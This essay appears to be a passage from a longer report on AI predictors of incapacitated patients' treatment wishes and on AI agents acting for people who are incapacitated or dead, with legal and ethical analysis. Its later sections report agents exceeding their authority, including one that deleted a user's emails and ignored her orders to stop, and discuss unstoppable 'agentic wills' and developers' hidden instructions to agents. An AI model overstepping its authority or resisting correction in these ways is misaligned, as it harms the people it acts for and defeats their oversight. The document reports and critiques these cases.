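This second version shows a danger, but it weakens the argument that a P4 must be either unnecessary or unhelpful. Alice's records contain relevant evidence, so the P4 isn't guessing from general patterns alone, but the evidence doesn't settle the question, so someone still has to interpret it. Developers could reduce the danger by including each message's date and recipient in the training material.

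The argument's larger gap is that it ignores how much weak clues can show when combined. Ruth's records might contain no statement about life support but many weak clues about how she makes decisions. Perhaps she stopped taking a drug because of its side effects, left the hospital early after breaking her hip, and told a friend that his third round of chemotherapy was a mistake. Suppose her family initially thinks she is as likely to accept a burdensome treatment as to refuse it, then finds five such clues. Each is twice as likely to be true of someone who would refuse as of someone who would accept. One clue raises the probability that she would refuse only from 50 to 67 percent, but all five raise it to 97 percent if they are independent.

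So a set of records can be informative even if no single record shows what Ruth wanted. A program might notice and combine clues that her niece would overlook, but it might also combine them badly. If all five clues came from one miserable week in the hospital, together they might be little more informative than one.

Marchegiani could reply that families should still see the clues and combine them themselves. That would be better if relatives interpreted such evidence at least as well as a program, but they often project their own wishes onto patients. Marchegiani accepts that accuracy is an empirical question and wants researchers to compare the P4 both with human surrogates and with a tool that retrieves evidence. If the P4 were much more accurate, families would have to decide how much accuracy was worth giving up to see the evidence for themselves.

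The argument also draws too sharp a line between Ruth's own values and patterns in the population. If Ruth wrote that she dreaded machines, her niece would infer that Ruth might refuse a ventilator, partly from knowing how people who say such things usually feel about ventilators. Anyone who uses an old remark to predict a new decision needs some general knowledge of people. A P3 and a P4 differ in how much they rely on it.

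### Retrieving the patient's own words

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Ruth's records and show her family what she wrote. The program would divide the records into passages, keeping the date and source of each, and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can find a relevant remark even if it shares no words with the question. A doctor would enter the decision, and the program would write one statement for the treatment and one against. It would then find the passages closest in meaning to each statement and show them in two lists, with links to the originals.

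Alice's family might see an email from July 2021 telling her sister that living hooked up to machines is "not living". Against that, they might see a message from November 2020, sent during an illness scare, saying she didn't want to leave her children alone. They would know when she wrote each one and to whom, and could judge whether she meant it.

This is a good way to handle evidence, especially because relatives can check it. But the program would still have to interpret the passages to sort them. In Marchegiani's example, Alice's registration as an organ donor is listed as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she may have wanted it. Neither conclusion follows. Plenty of organ donors, for example, want doctors to do everything they can to save them. Two lists of three passages can also make the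 evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't. And a search for statements about life support could easily miss the hip and the chemotherapy.

Retrieval also exposes more of a patient's private life. A search of Ruth's messages might show her niece what Ruth thought of her, or reveal a friend's secret. Marchegiani acknowledges that showing messages word for word makes this risk greater than with a P4, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

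The two proposals may be more similar than they seem. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its prediction by citing an email from June 6, 1990, in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. That explanation is useful only if the email exists. Marchegiani points out that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document, so the system would also have to retrieve the email. A program could find relevant passages first, base its prediction on them and show the family both. Relatives could then read the passages and make their own prediction before looking at the program's.

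### Objections to using language models

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin questions whether language models suit this task at all. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and Sharadin sees no reason to expect this to make them good at predicting medical choices. Climate models also make predictions, but that doesn't make them suitable for predicting whether a patient would want antibiotics.

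The comparison with climate models is unfair, because people write a great deal about illness, fear and what they would put up with, and language models train on such writing. These models can also do many things that their training task would not suggest. But this shows only that a P4 is worth testing, because a model can imitate Ruth's phrasing perfectly and still wrongly predict her choice about the antibiotics.

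A more practical objection is that small changes to a prompt, such as in its punctuation or politeness, can change a model's answer. Ruth's niece and her doctor might describe the same pneumonia in different words and get opposite predictions. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could combine the answers to several wordings or let families use only prompts that researchers had tested. They add that wording affects people's answers too, which is true, but a family can ask Ruth's brother what he meant. At a minimum, the program should answer the question in many wordings and report no prediction if the answers conflict, though answers that agree could still be wrong.

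Sharadin also asks how doctors should choose between versions of a P4 that disagree. A model trained on Ruth's emails might predict she would accept treatment, while one trained on her medical records predicts she would refuse. If relatives could choose after seeing both results, they could pick the prediction they preferred. Ruth or the hospital should therefore choose the version in advance.

Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its score by making people easier to predict. Recommendation systems may do this when they push viewers toward certain kinds of video. It is hard to see how a P4 could do this to an unconscious patient, whose past wishes are already fixed. The objection matters more for systems that people use while they are well. For example, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient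 co-pilot", now in development, that would learn a person's priorities through a series of scenarios. If it suggested answers, people might adopt them. Asking people to decide before they see a suggestion, as the prototype with 15 participants did, would reduce this risk.

### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Critics of the P3 also argued that it would fail to respect patients' autonomy even if it were accurate. Sharadin compares using it to sentencing an offender more harshly because people of the same race reoffend more often. On this view, what other 78-year-old women want is the wrong kind of reason for deciding how to treat Ruth. Earp and colleagues designed the P4, which uses the patient's own statements and choices, partly to meet this objection.

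Some critics reply that a machine still can't appreciate Ruth's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that this would hold a P4 to a higher standard than relatives. If Ruth had told her niece that she didn't want antibiotics and never explained why, nobody would accuse the niece of disrespect for reporting it. This is a good answer to the complaint about reasons, but in that example Ruth made the decision herself and told someone, and a P4 would mostly be useful when she hadn't.

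Marco Annoni, as Marchegiani describes, argues that respecting someone's autonomy means following a preference she expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. A program that correctly infers Ruth's preference from her emails has not found a decision she made. Annoni seems right about what gives a directive its authority, so a prediction should never override a directive that covers the situation. But when Ruth left no decision, her niece's guess isn't her decision either, so Annoni's argument gives no reason to prefer a less accurate guess to a more accurate one.

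Patients may also care how other people work out their wishes. Ruth might want her niece to get the right answer but hate the idea of a program reading her letters. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse a P4 or exclude particular sources, such as old social media posts. They list several options for patients who never said whether they would allow one, including asking relatives for consent and using only public information, but don't choose between them.

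Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. If Ruth did this while she still has capacity, the prediction would become her own decision, with the authority that Annoni wants. But the form would be weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to accept choices already marked on a form. Ruth should answer the questions first and then compare her answers with the draft.

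Earp and colleagues also answer a question from the critic Schwan about what a P4 should predict. Suppose a patient always refused injections because she was terrified of needles. The most accurate prediction is that she would refuse an intravenous drug, but Earp and colleagues think she should get it if it fits her deeper values. This aim is reasonable and close to what a considered preference means. But it requires the program's designers to separate a patient's values from her fears, which is difficult, and more so for a fear of dependence than for a fear of needles.

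### Biased records and missing people

Programs trained on medical records may also learn from how hospitals have treated people. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A program that found the pattern might predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation. Her record may look the same whether she declined an order because of her faith or because she feared that doctors would neglect her. The prediction would fit her values in the first case, but in the second it would reproduce the effect of her fear even in a hospital she trusted.

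Ignoring race wouldn't necessarily help, since a program could then predict the majority's preferences for patients who don't share them. An average score can hide this problem. In a hypothetical case, a program could be right about 74 percent of patients in a group making up 90 percent of the population, but only 40 percent of the others, and still score 70.6 percent overall. Developers should therefore report accuracy for each group, and report separately how often the program wrongly predicts that someone would refuse treatment.

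Other people may be missing from the data. Rid and Wendler worry that people who refuse to think or talk about death will also refuse to take part in a survey about it. These people are the least likely to leave instructions, so a P3 would have the least information about the patients who most needed its predictions. Relatives might also supply wrong details, for example by assuming the patient was as religious as they are.

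A P4 has a different gap, because a woman of 78 who prefers to talk on the telephone may leave it almost no material compared with someone who posts about her health every week. Posts may also be a poor guide to what people think, since people often choose what to post to impress others. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present polished versions of themselves in advance care planning, and that a P4 could use interviews and medical records instead. Those sources help people who see doctors often and agree to be interviewed.

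### Why nobody can check the prediction that matters

All these accuracy figures come from people who could say what they wanted, or from synthetic patients. If a program predicts that Ruth would refuse antibiotics and her doctors withhold them, she will probably die, and nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If they treat her and she recovers, she can give an opinion, but it may differ from the one she would have given before, because her illness may have changed her mind and she knows that the treatment worked. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that interviews with survivors introduce hindsight bias.

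This feedback is also one-sided, because only patients who survive can give it. A hospital that judged its program by what survivors said could learn that it had treated people who didn't want treatment, but it would never learn that it had withheld treatment from people who wanted it and died without it, which is usually the worse mistake.

Earp and colleagues recommend two partial solutions. Researchers can keep testing programs and surrogates on the same hypothetical questions, which at least makes the comparison fair. They can also get closer to the real situation by studying people who are close to losing capacity. They would compare predictions based on earlier records with what these people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterward.

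Ruth's family could run their own small test while she can still answer. Ruth could say what she would want in 20 situations and why, and her niece could give the program half of the answers. The niece and the program would then each predict the other ten. Ten answers would be too few to show which of them predicts better in general, but Ruth could look at each wrong prediction and explain why it didn't fit her.

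## AI agents acting for people who are incapacitated or dead

A program that predicts what Ruth would want leaves the decision to her niece, but an AI agent could also carry the decision out. Suppose Ruth, while well, connected an agent to her bank account and email so that it could pay her bills, give money to charity and answer her messages. After a stroke or her death, the agent could carry on as before, and her bank and friends might not notice any difference.

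### What happens to authority that Ruth has delegated

A person who acts for someone else normally does so under that person's control. When the person being represented dies, they can no longer exercise control, so the authority ends and an executor takes over. The authority often ends at incapacity too, when the person most needs help. A durable power of attorney prevents this by staying in force. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority*, for example, a power of attorney ends at incapacity unless it is durable, and it always ends at death.

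Ruth's niece could act both under a power of attorney and as executor, but her job would change when Ruth died. Until then, she would spend Ruth's money for Ruth's benefit. Afterwards, she would pay Ruth's debts and give the rest to whoever the will names.

An AI agent can't serve as an attorney or trustee. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) reproduces Adrian McCullagh's argument that today's AI systems lack legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, hold property or take on the duties of either role. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) explains that Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's latest restatement of agency law, similarly regards such a system as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys.

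The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, so people have to answer for what it does. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a California statute seems to reject the defense that the AI acted autonomously, though defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. If Ruth's niece left the agent running and it sent Ruth's savings to a fraudster, a court might hold the niece, the developer, or both responsible.

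Ruth's incapacity also removes a safeguard. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a user's right to authorize an automated proxy as revocable and limited in scope, because the user must be able to end the proxy's access. Ruth can't do that after a severe stroke. If the niece has a durable power of attorney, she can stop the agent on Ruth's behalf, provided she knows it exists and can get into the account.

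### Whose instructions control Ruth's accounts

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), or RUFADAA, is a model law on who may see a person's electronic records after death or incapacity. Most American states have adopted it, according to Nolo's *The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA)*. When instructions conflict, a company follows them in this order:

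1. what the user chose in the company's own online tool for this purpose, if she could change that choice at any time
2. what she wrote in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record
3. the company's terms of service.

If the terms don't cover the matter, the model law's default rules let an executor get a list of whom Ruth wrote to and when. To get the contents of her messages, the executor needs Ruth's consent or a court order.

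The drafters ranked the online tool first because it gives "the clearest possible indication of the user's intent" about that account. But Ruth might have clicked "share with no one" in 2016 while setting up a new phone, then spent a month on a will that lets her niece read her messages. The company would follow the online setting, not the will. This rule is easy for companies to apply, and Ruth can avoid the result by changing the setting, but her click is much weaker evidence of a considered preference than her will.

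Access to records is also different from permission to act. The drafters explain that RUFADAA does not give a niece who can see Ruth's online bank records the power to move the money, which must come from somewhere else, such as the power of attorney. A company may also choose to give her a copy of the records instead of access to the account, and the AI agent could then lose the connection it had been using.

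### How an agent could tell that Ruth is incapacitated or dead

Companies have no shared way to learn that a user has lost capacity or died. Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026), in *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, found no widely adopted framework that ties delegated access to either event, and no standard way to correct a mistaken report. Relatives often use the person's password, so neither the company nor anyone who receives a message can tell them from the account's owner. In 2025 a dead congressman's social media account promoted a candidate for his seat. An AI agent that logs in as the user is just as hard to tell from the owner. Flanagan and colleagues want companies to give delegates separate credentials that are limited in scope and can be checked and revoked.

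A person's silence is ambiguous, so an agent that tries to work out what has happened may get it wrong. CINA Radio's *I Love You* (2026) reports that an AI researcher fell ill and went to bed without telling the agents running on the researcher's computer. Over the next six hours, the agents searched local files, sent more than 60 messages and tried to call emergency services. If the researcher had been having a stroke, the call would have been right. Thin evidence often justifies raising an alarm, which someone can quickly cancel, but it would not justify giving a relative control of the bank account.

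*Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026) asks what an agent designed to accept correction should do when its principal dies. Harms used to think it should finish its current order and then shut down, or switch to a successor if the principal had named one. He now thinks it should stop acting but keep listening, so that people can still correct it if it is wrong about the death. Stopping is also better for Ruth. If she had told the agent to send $5,000 to the river charity and died before it made the transfer, finishing the order would mean spending money that her executor now controls.

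### What happened when people trained an agent

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* is a Singapore study from December 2025 in which 15 people taught an AI proxy their wishes about resuscitation. Each participant first told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside.

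Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference during the training. What they valued in daily life stayed fairly stable, but their goals for care and their limits on pain and expense changed more. One woman lowered both limits from 5 to 1 on a ten-point scale after reading about a long decline that ended in a nursing home. A form she completed before thinking about that decline would have recorded both limits as 5.

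Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87 percent. But they had made their own decisions before seeing each recommendation, and the two matched in only 56 cases. In the other 19, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and in nine of those the participant then accepted its recommendation. Always guessing the most common choice in each scenario would have matched participants' first decisions in 53 cases.

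The researchers hadn't expected this. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation from a system they believed knew them. One participant said, "I felt the bot was training me" to plan properly. Another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him. The researchers could have learned more by asking the same questions a month later without the agent.

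Participants imagined four roles for such a system, which differ in how much control people keep and how much the agent does on its own:

| Role | Human control | Agent autonomy | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with decisions | High | Low | Ask about the person's values and leave the choice to people |
| Educational tool | Low | Low | Let people rehearse decisions that have no real effect |
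| Proxy with human sign-off | High | High | Argue for the patient's wishes, with a person making the final decision |
| Legal proxy | Low | High | Uphold the patient's wishes even if relatives object |

The case for using the agent as a legal proxy came partly from experience. One man said he panicked when his mother was dying and told the doctor the wrong thing, though she had asked for a quiet death. A woman preferred the agent to relatives who would keep her alive at any cost. Others thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a machine. The researchers favor a compromise, an advocate that would explain the patient's wishes to her family and doctors without replacing them.

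### When the assistant helps to write the wishes

If an agent can change a person's mind while she trains it, a directive she writes with its help may partly reflect the agent's influence. The agent might later cite that directive as proof of what she wanted.

Help from AI can still be valuable. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website with three AI assistants. One interviews users about their values, another answers medical questions, and the third goes through the consequences of each option. In a comparison with 12 participants, the assistants improved how well people explored their values, how much they knew and how confident they felt, and 11 of the 12 preferred the version with assistants. But these measures don't show whether the assistants moved anyone toward a choice they would later regret, and people can feel more confident in a preference that somebody else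 gave them.

Before building the site, Hsu and colleagues observed consultations at a hospital in Taiwan and interviewed the staff. A social worker recalled someone who said nothing during a consultation and then chose to receive every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions, and the person turned out to want a dignified death and signed a new document. The questions may have uncovered what the person wanted all along, or the person may have given in to pressure from the family. The new document can't show which happened, but a record of the conversation might.

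English courts would rarely call this kind of influence undue, because the law forbids coercion but allows persuasion, and an assistant that asks polite questions coerces nobody. It could still have a large effect through what it mentions first. Staff told Hsu and colleagues that many people think of a feeding tube through the nose as routine, when it is extremely uncomfortable. Ruth should know that, and also that a tube can extend life. An assistant that always began with the discomfort would probably get more refusals than one that began with the extra months.

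When a nephew helps an old woman write her will, a court can ask whether he was in the room and what he inherited. An AI assistant inherits nothing, but its developer may have interests of its own. Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* argues that developers have a persistent, hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favor stores that share revenue with its developer. A company that sold nursing care could adjust how its assistant describes life in a nursing home. It could influence thousands of advance directives at once, and each would look like an individual choice.

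Ruth should answer before she sees any suggestion, and she should keep the whole conversation, because a summary by the assistant would leave out its leading questions. A week later, her niece could ask her about feeding tubes again with the assistant switched off. If Ruth gives the same answer for the same reasons, her family has much less cause to worry that the answer came from the assistant.

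### Simulations of the dead

An agent could also speak as Ruth. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that simulate dead people from their emails, photos and voice recordings. The term comes from the researchers Morris and Brubaker, who use it for AI representations of the dead that can also act. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) summarizes Morris and Brubaker's scheme, in which these systems vary along seven dimensions. The important ones here are whether the person commissioned the ghost herself, whether it speaks as her or about her, and whether it keeps changing after she dies. The others are when someone deploys it, how many versions exist, whether it has a body, and what kind of being it represents.

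In May 2025 an American news report described a sentencing hearing in Arizona at which an AI likeness of the victim, Christopher Pelkey, addressed the man who had killed him. Pelkey's sister had written the words. She may have known better than anyone what he would have said, and it would have been normal for her to tell the court so in her own voice. But the likeness made her opinion look like his testimony. Flanagan and colleagues say of such recreations in general that the words come from whoever made the avatar, even if the dead person would have agreed with all of them.

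A recorded wish is something the person said or wrote, and relatives can ask when and to whom, while a generated wish is one that a program composes later. If a simulation of Ruth tells her niece to keep the house, the niece learns at most what the program predicts from Ruth's records. The niece already has Ruth's actual request, and the simulation can't add a second one, however much it sounds like Ruth. A cloned voice reading a letter that Ruth wrote is a mixed case, because the voice is artificial but the wish is recorded.

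Relatives can lose track of this difference. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a Fudan University study of 26 people who had each talked to such a simulation for at least a month. One woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother, which replied that it had been windy that day and that the girl had refused to wear her scarf. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the program had made it up. The philosopher Helena Ward calls such effects mnemonic distortion. If Ruth's niece talked to a simulation every evening for a year, she might sincerely misreport what Ruth had wanted.

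American law on these likenesses is unsettled, according to ElderLawAnswers, so Ruth would do well to leave instructions. She could copy a rule that some Christian participants in Hu and Long's project wrote, which says that the agent may speak about them but never as them.

### Ruth's agent after her stroke and after her death

Suppose Ruth lives in the United States and has signed a durable power of attorney naming her niece, who is also her executor. Her AI agent has paid the household bills for three years. Ruth then has a stroke that leaves her unable to manage money, and she dies eight months later.

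| Act | Evidence of what Ruth wants | Authority | Can anyone undo it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills after the stroke | Strong: she has paid the same bills for years | Niece, as attorney | Usually, with a refund | Pay familiar bills up to a limit, and ask the niece about others |
| Charity after the stroke | Mixed: a large gift in her will but none in her lifetime | Doubtful, even for the niece | Only if the charity agrees | Pause and ask the niece |
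| Letters after the stroke | Weak for anything new | Ruth, if she can still decide; otherwise the niece, in her own name | No | Ask Ruth, then the niece |
| Bills after death | Strong, but her habits no longer settle it | Executor | Sometimes | Pause and send the executor a list |
| Charity after death | Strong: she put it in her will | Executor, under the will | Not easily | Leave it to the executor |
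| Letters after death | Strong for letters she wrote, weak for new ones | Executor, in her own name | No | Ask the executor; deliver only what Ruth wrote |

Paying Ruth's regular bills is the easiest case. She still needs heating after the stroke, and the agent is following an instruction she gave while well, much as a bank follows a standing order. The niece should confirm the arrangement as soon as she can, because she now has legal authority. If a roofer unexpectedly sends a bill for $9,000, the agent should forward it to the niece, even if the roof does leak.

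The gift to charity shows that evidence of a wish can exist without authority to carry it out. Ruth's will is the same document after her stroke and after her death. But while she is alive, it shows only that she wanted the charity to have what was left when she no longer needed money, and she may now need years of nursing care. The niece would also have to check whether her power of attorney lets her make gifts. Once Ruth dies, her executor has to carry out the gift, but the agent still shouldn't send the money before Ruth's debts are paid, because they might reduce the amount.

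Writing letters may be the agent's riskiest task, even though it looks harmless. Suppose Ruth's brother emails after her stroke to ask whether she has forgiven him for an old quarrel. The agent could draw on thousands of her messages to write a warm, convincing yes. He would believe that Ruth had forgiven him, and nobody could fully undo that. Ruth may still be able to answer him with a nod, even if she can't follow a bank statement, so somebody should ask her. If she can't answer, her niece can write to him as herself. Once the executor has confirmed Ruth's death, the agent could deliver a letter that Ruth had written to him and saved.

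A simple rule can help decide whether to wait. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth would want the act, *H* the harm of doing it if she wouldn't, and *D* the harm of delay if she would. Acting is better than waiting when:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *D*)

In a hypothetical case, paying an electricity bill by mistake would cost Ruth $10 of trouble, while failing to pay one she owed would cost her $90. Her agent should pay if it is more than 10 percent sure she owes the bill. If a mistaken $5,000 gift would lose her the full amount, and a delay would cost only the equivalent of $50, the agent should be more than 99 percent sure before giving the money. This rule covers only how strong the evidence must be, so an agent that was 99.9 percent sure about the gift would still need approval from someone with authority.

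The rule also makes it less important to know exactly when Ruth lost capacity. If she stops answering, the agent can keep paying the electricity bill and hold back the gift for a few days, which would be sensible whether she is in the hospital or on a boat without a signal.

### The case for wider discretion and the case for advice only

Some people have nobody like Ruth's niece. Six of the 15 people in the training study couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Relatives who are available may project their own wishes onto the patient or stand to inherit, whereas an AI agent has no inheritance to gain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues from autonomy, comparing an AI agent to a patient's surrogate and reasoning that blocking the delegate blocks the person's own exercise of authority. If Ruth chose the agent knowing what that involved, a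 hospital that refused to deal with it would be overruling her.

Hu and Long imagine the most extreme case, a speculative design in which people write an "agentic will". After their death, an AI agent with its own money would carry it out indefinitely, and no relative or court could intervene. The agents in the project are only simulations, but the requests came from real participants. One wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and fix the bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."

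An unstoppable AI agent would never betray its principal as Max Brod may have betrayed Kafka, but it also couldn't notice, as Brod did, that an instruction might not be what the person wanted. Hu and Long acknowledge that the need to trust living people has served as a safety valve. Courts limit wills because dead people can't foresee a leaking roof or a brother with nowhere to go. An unstoppable agent would remove those limits for anyone who could pay for the computing.

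The argument from autonomy is stronger, but the comparison with a human surrogate is imperfect because a surrogate owes the patient legal duties and a court can remove her. An AI agent owes no such duties, so the patient's protection has to come from people who can watch the agent and switch it off.

That matters because agents do exceed their instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in tests by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. It also reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent began deleting them anyway and ignored her messages telling it to stop. She had to run to her computer, which Ruth could not have done after her stroke.

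The strictest view is that an agent should only advise. It could find Ruth's old messages, list the bills and draft replies, but a person would have to approve each action. This is safer, but a niece with a job and children might take two weeks to approve an electricity bill, and she might soon approve everything without reading it. Advice can also change decisions. The participants who accepted the agent's answer over their own had received only a recommendation, and an exhausted relative may defer even more readily.

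The better arrangement is to let the agent act alone only on a short list of routine payments and leave everything else to a person. Ruth can write the list herself. *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, by a developer who writes as omodaka9375, proposes that owners decide in advance which tasks continue after death and for how long, which private memories the agent must erase, and whether it archives or deletes the rest. Ruth should add her niece's name, a spending limit and a date on which the agent stops unless her niece renews it. If she had no niece, she could appoint a lawyer or another professional instead. If she couldn't find anyone, she should make the list shorter, because nobody would be checking the agent.
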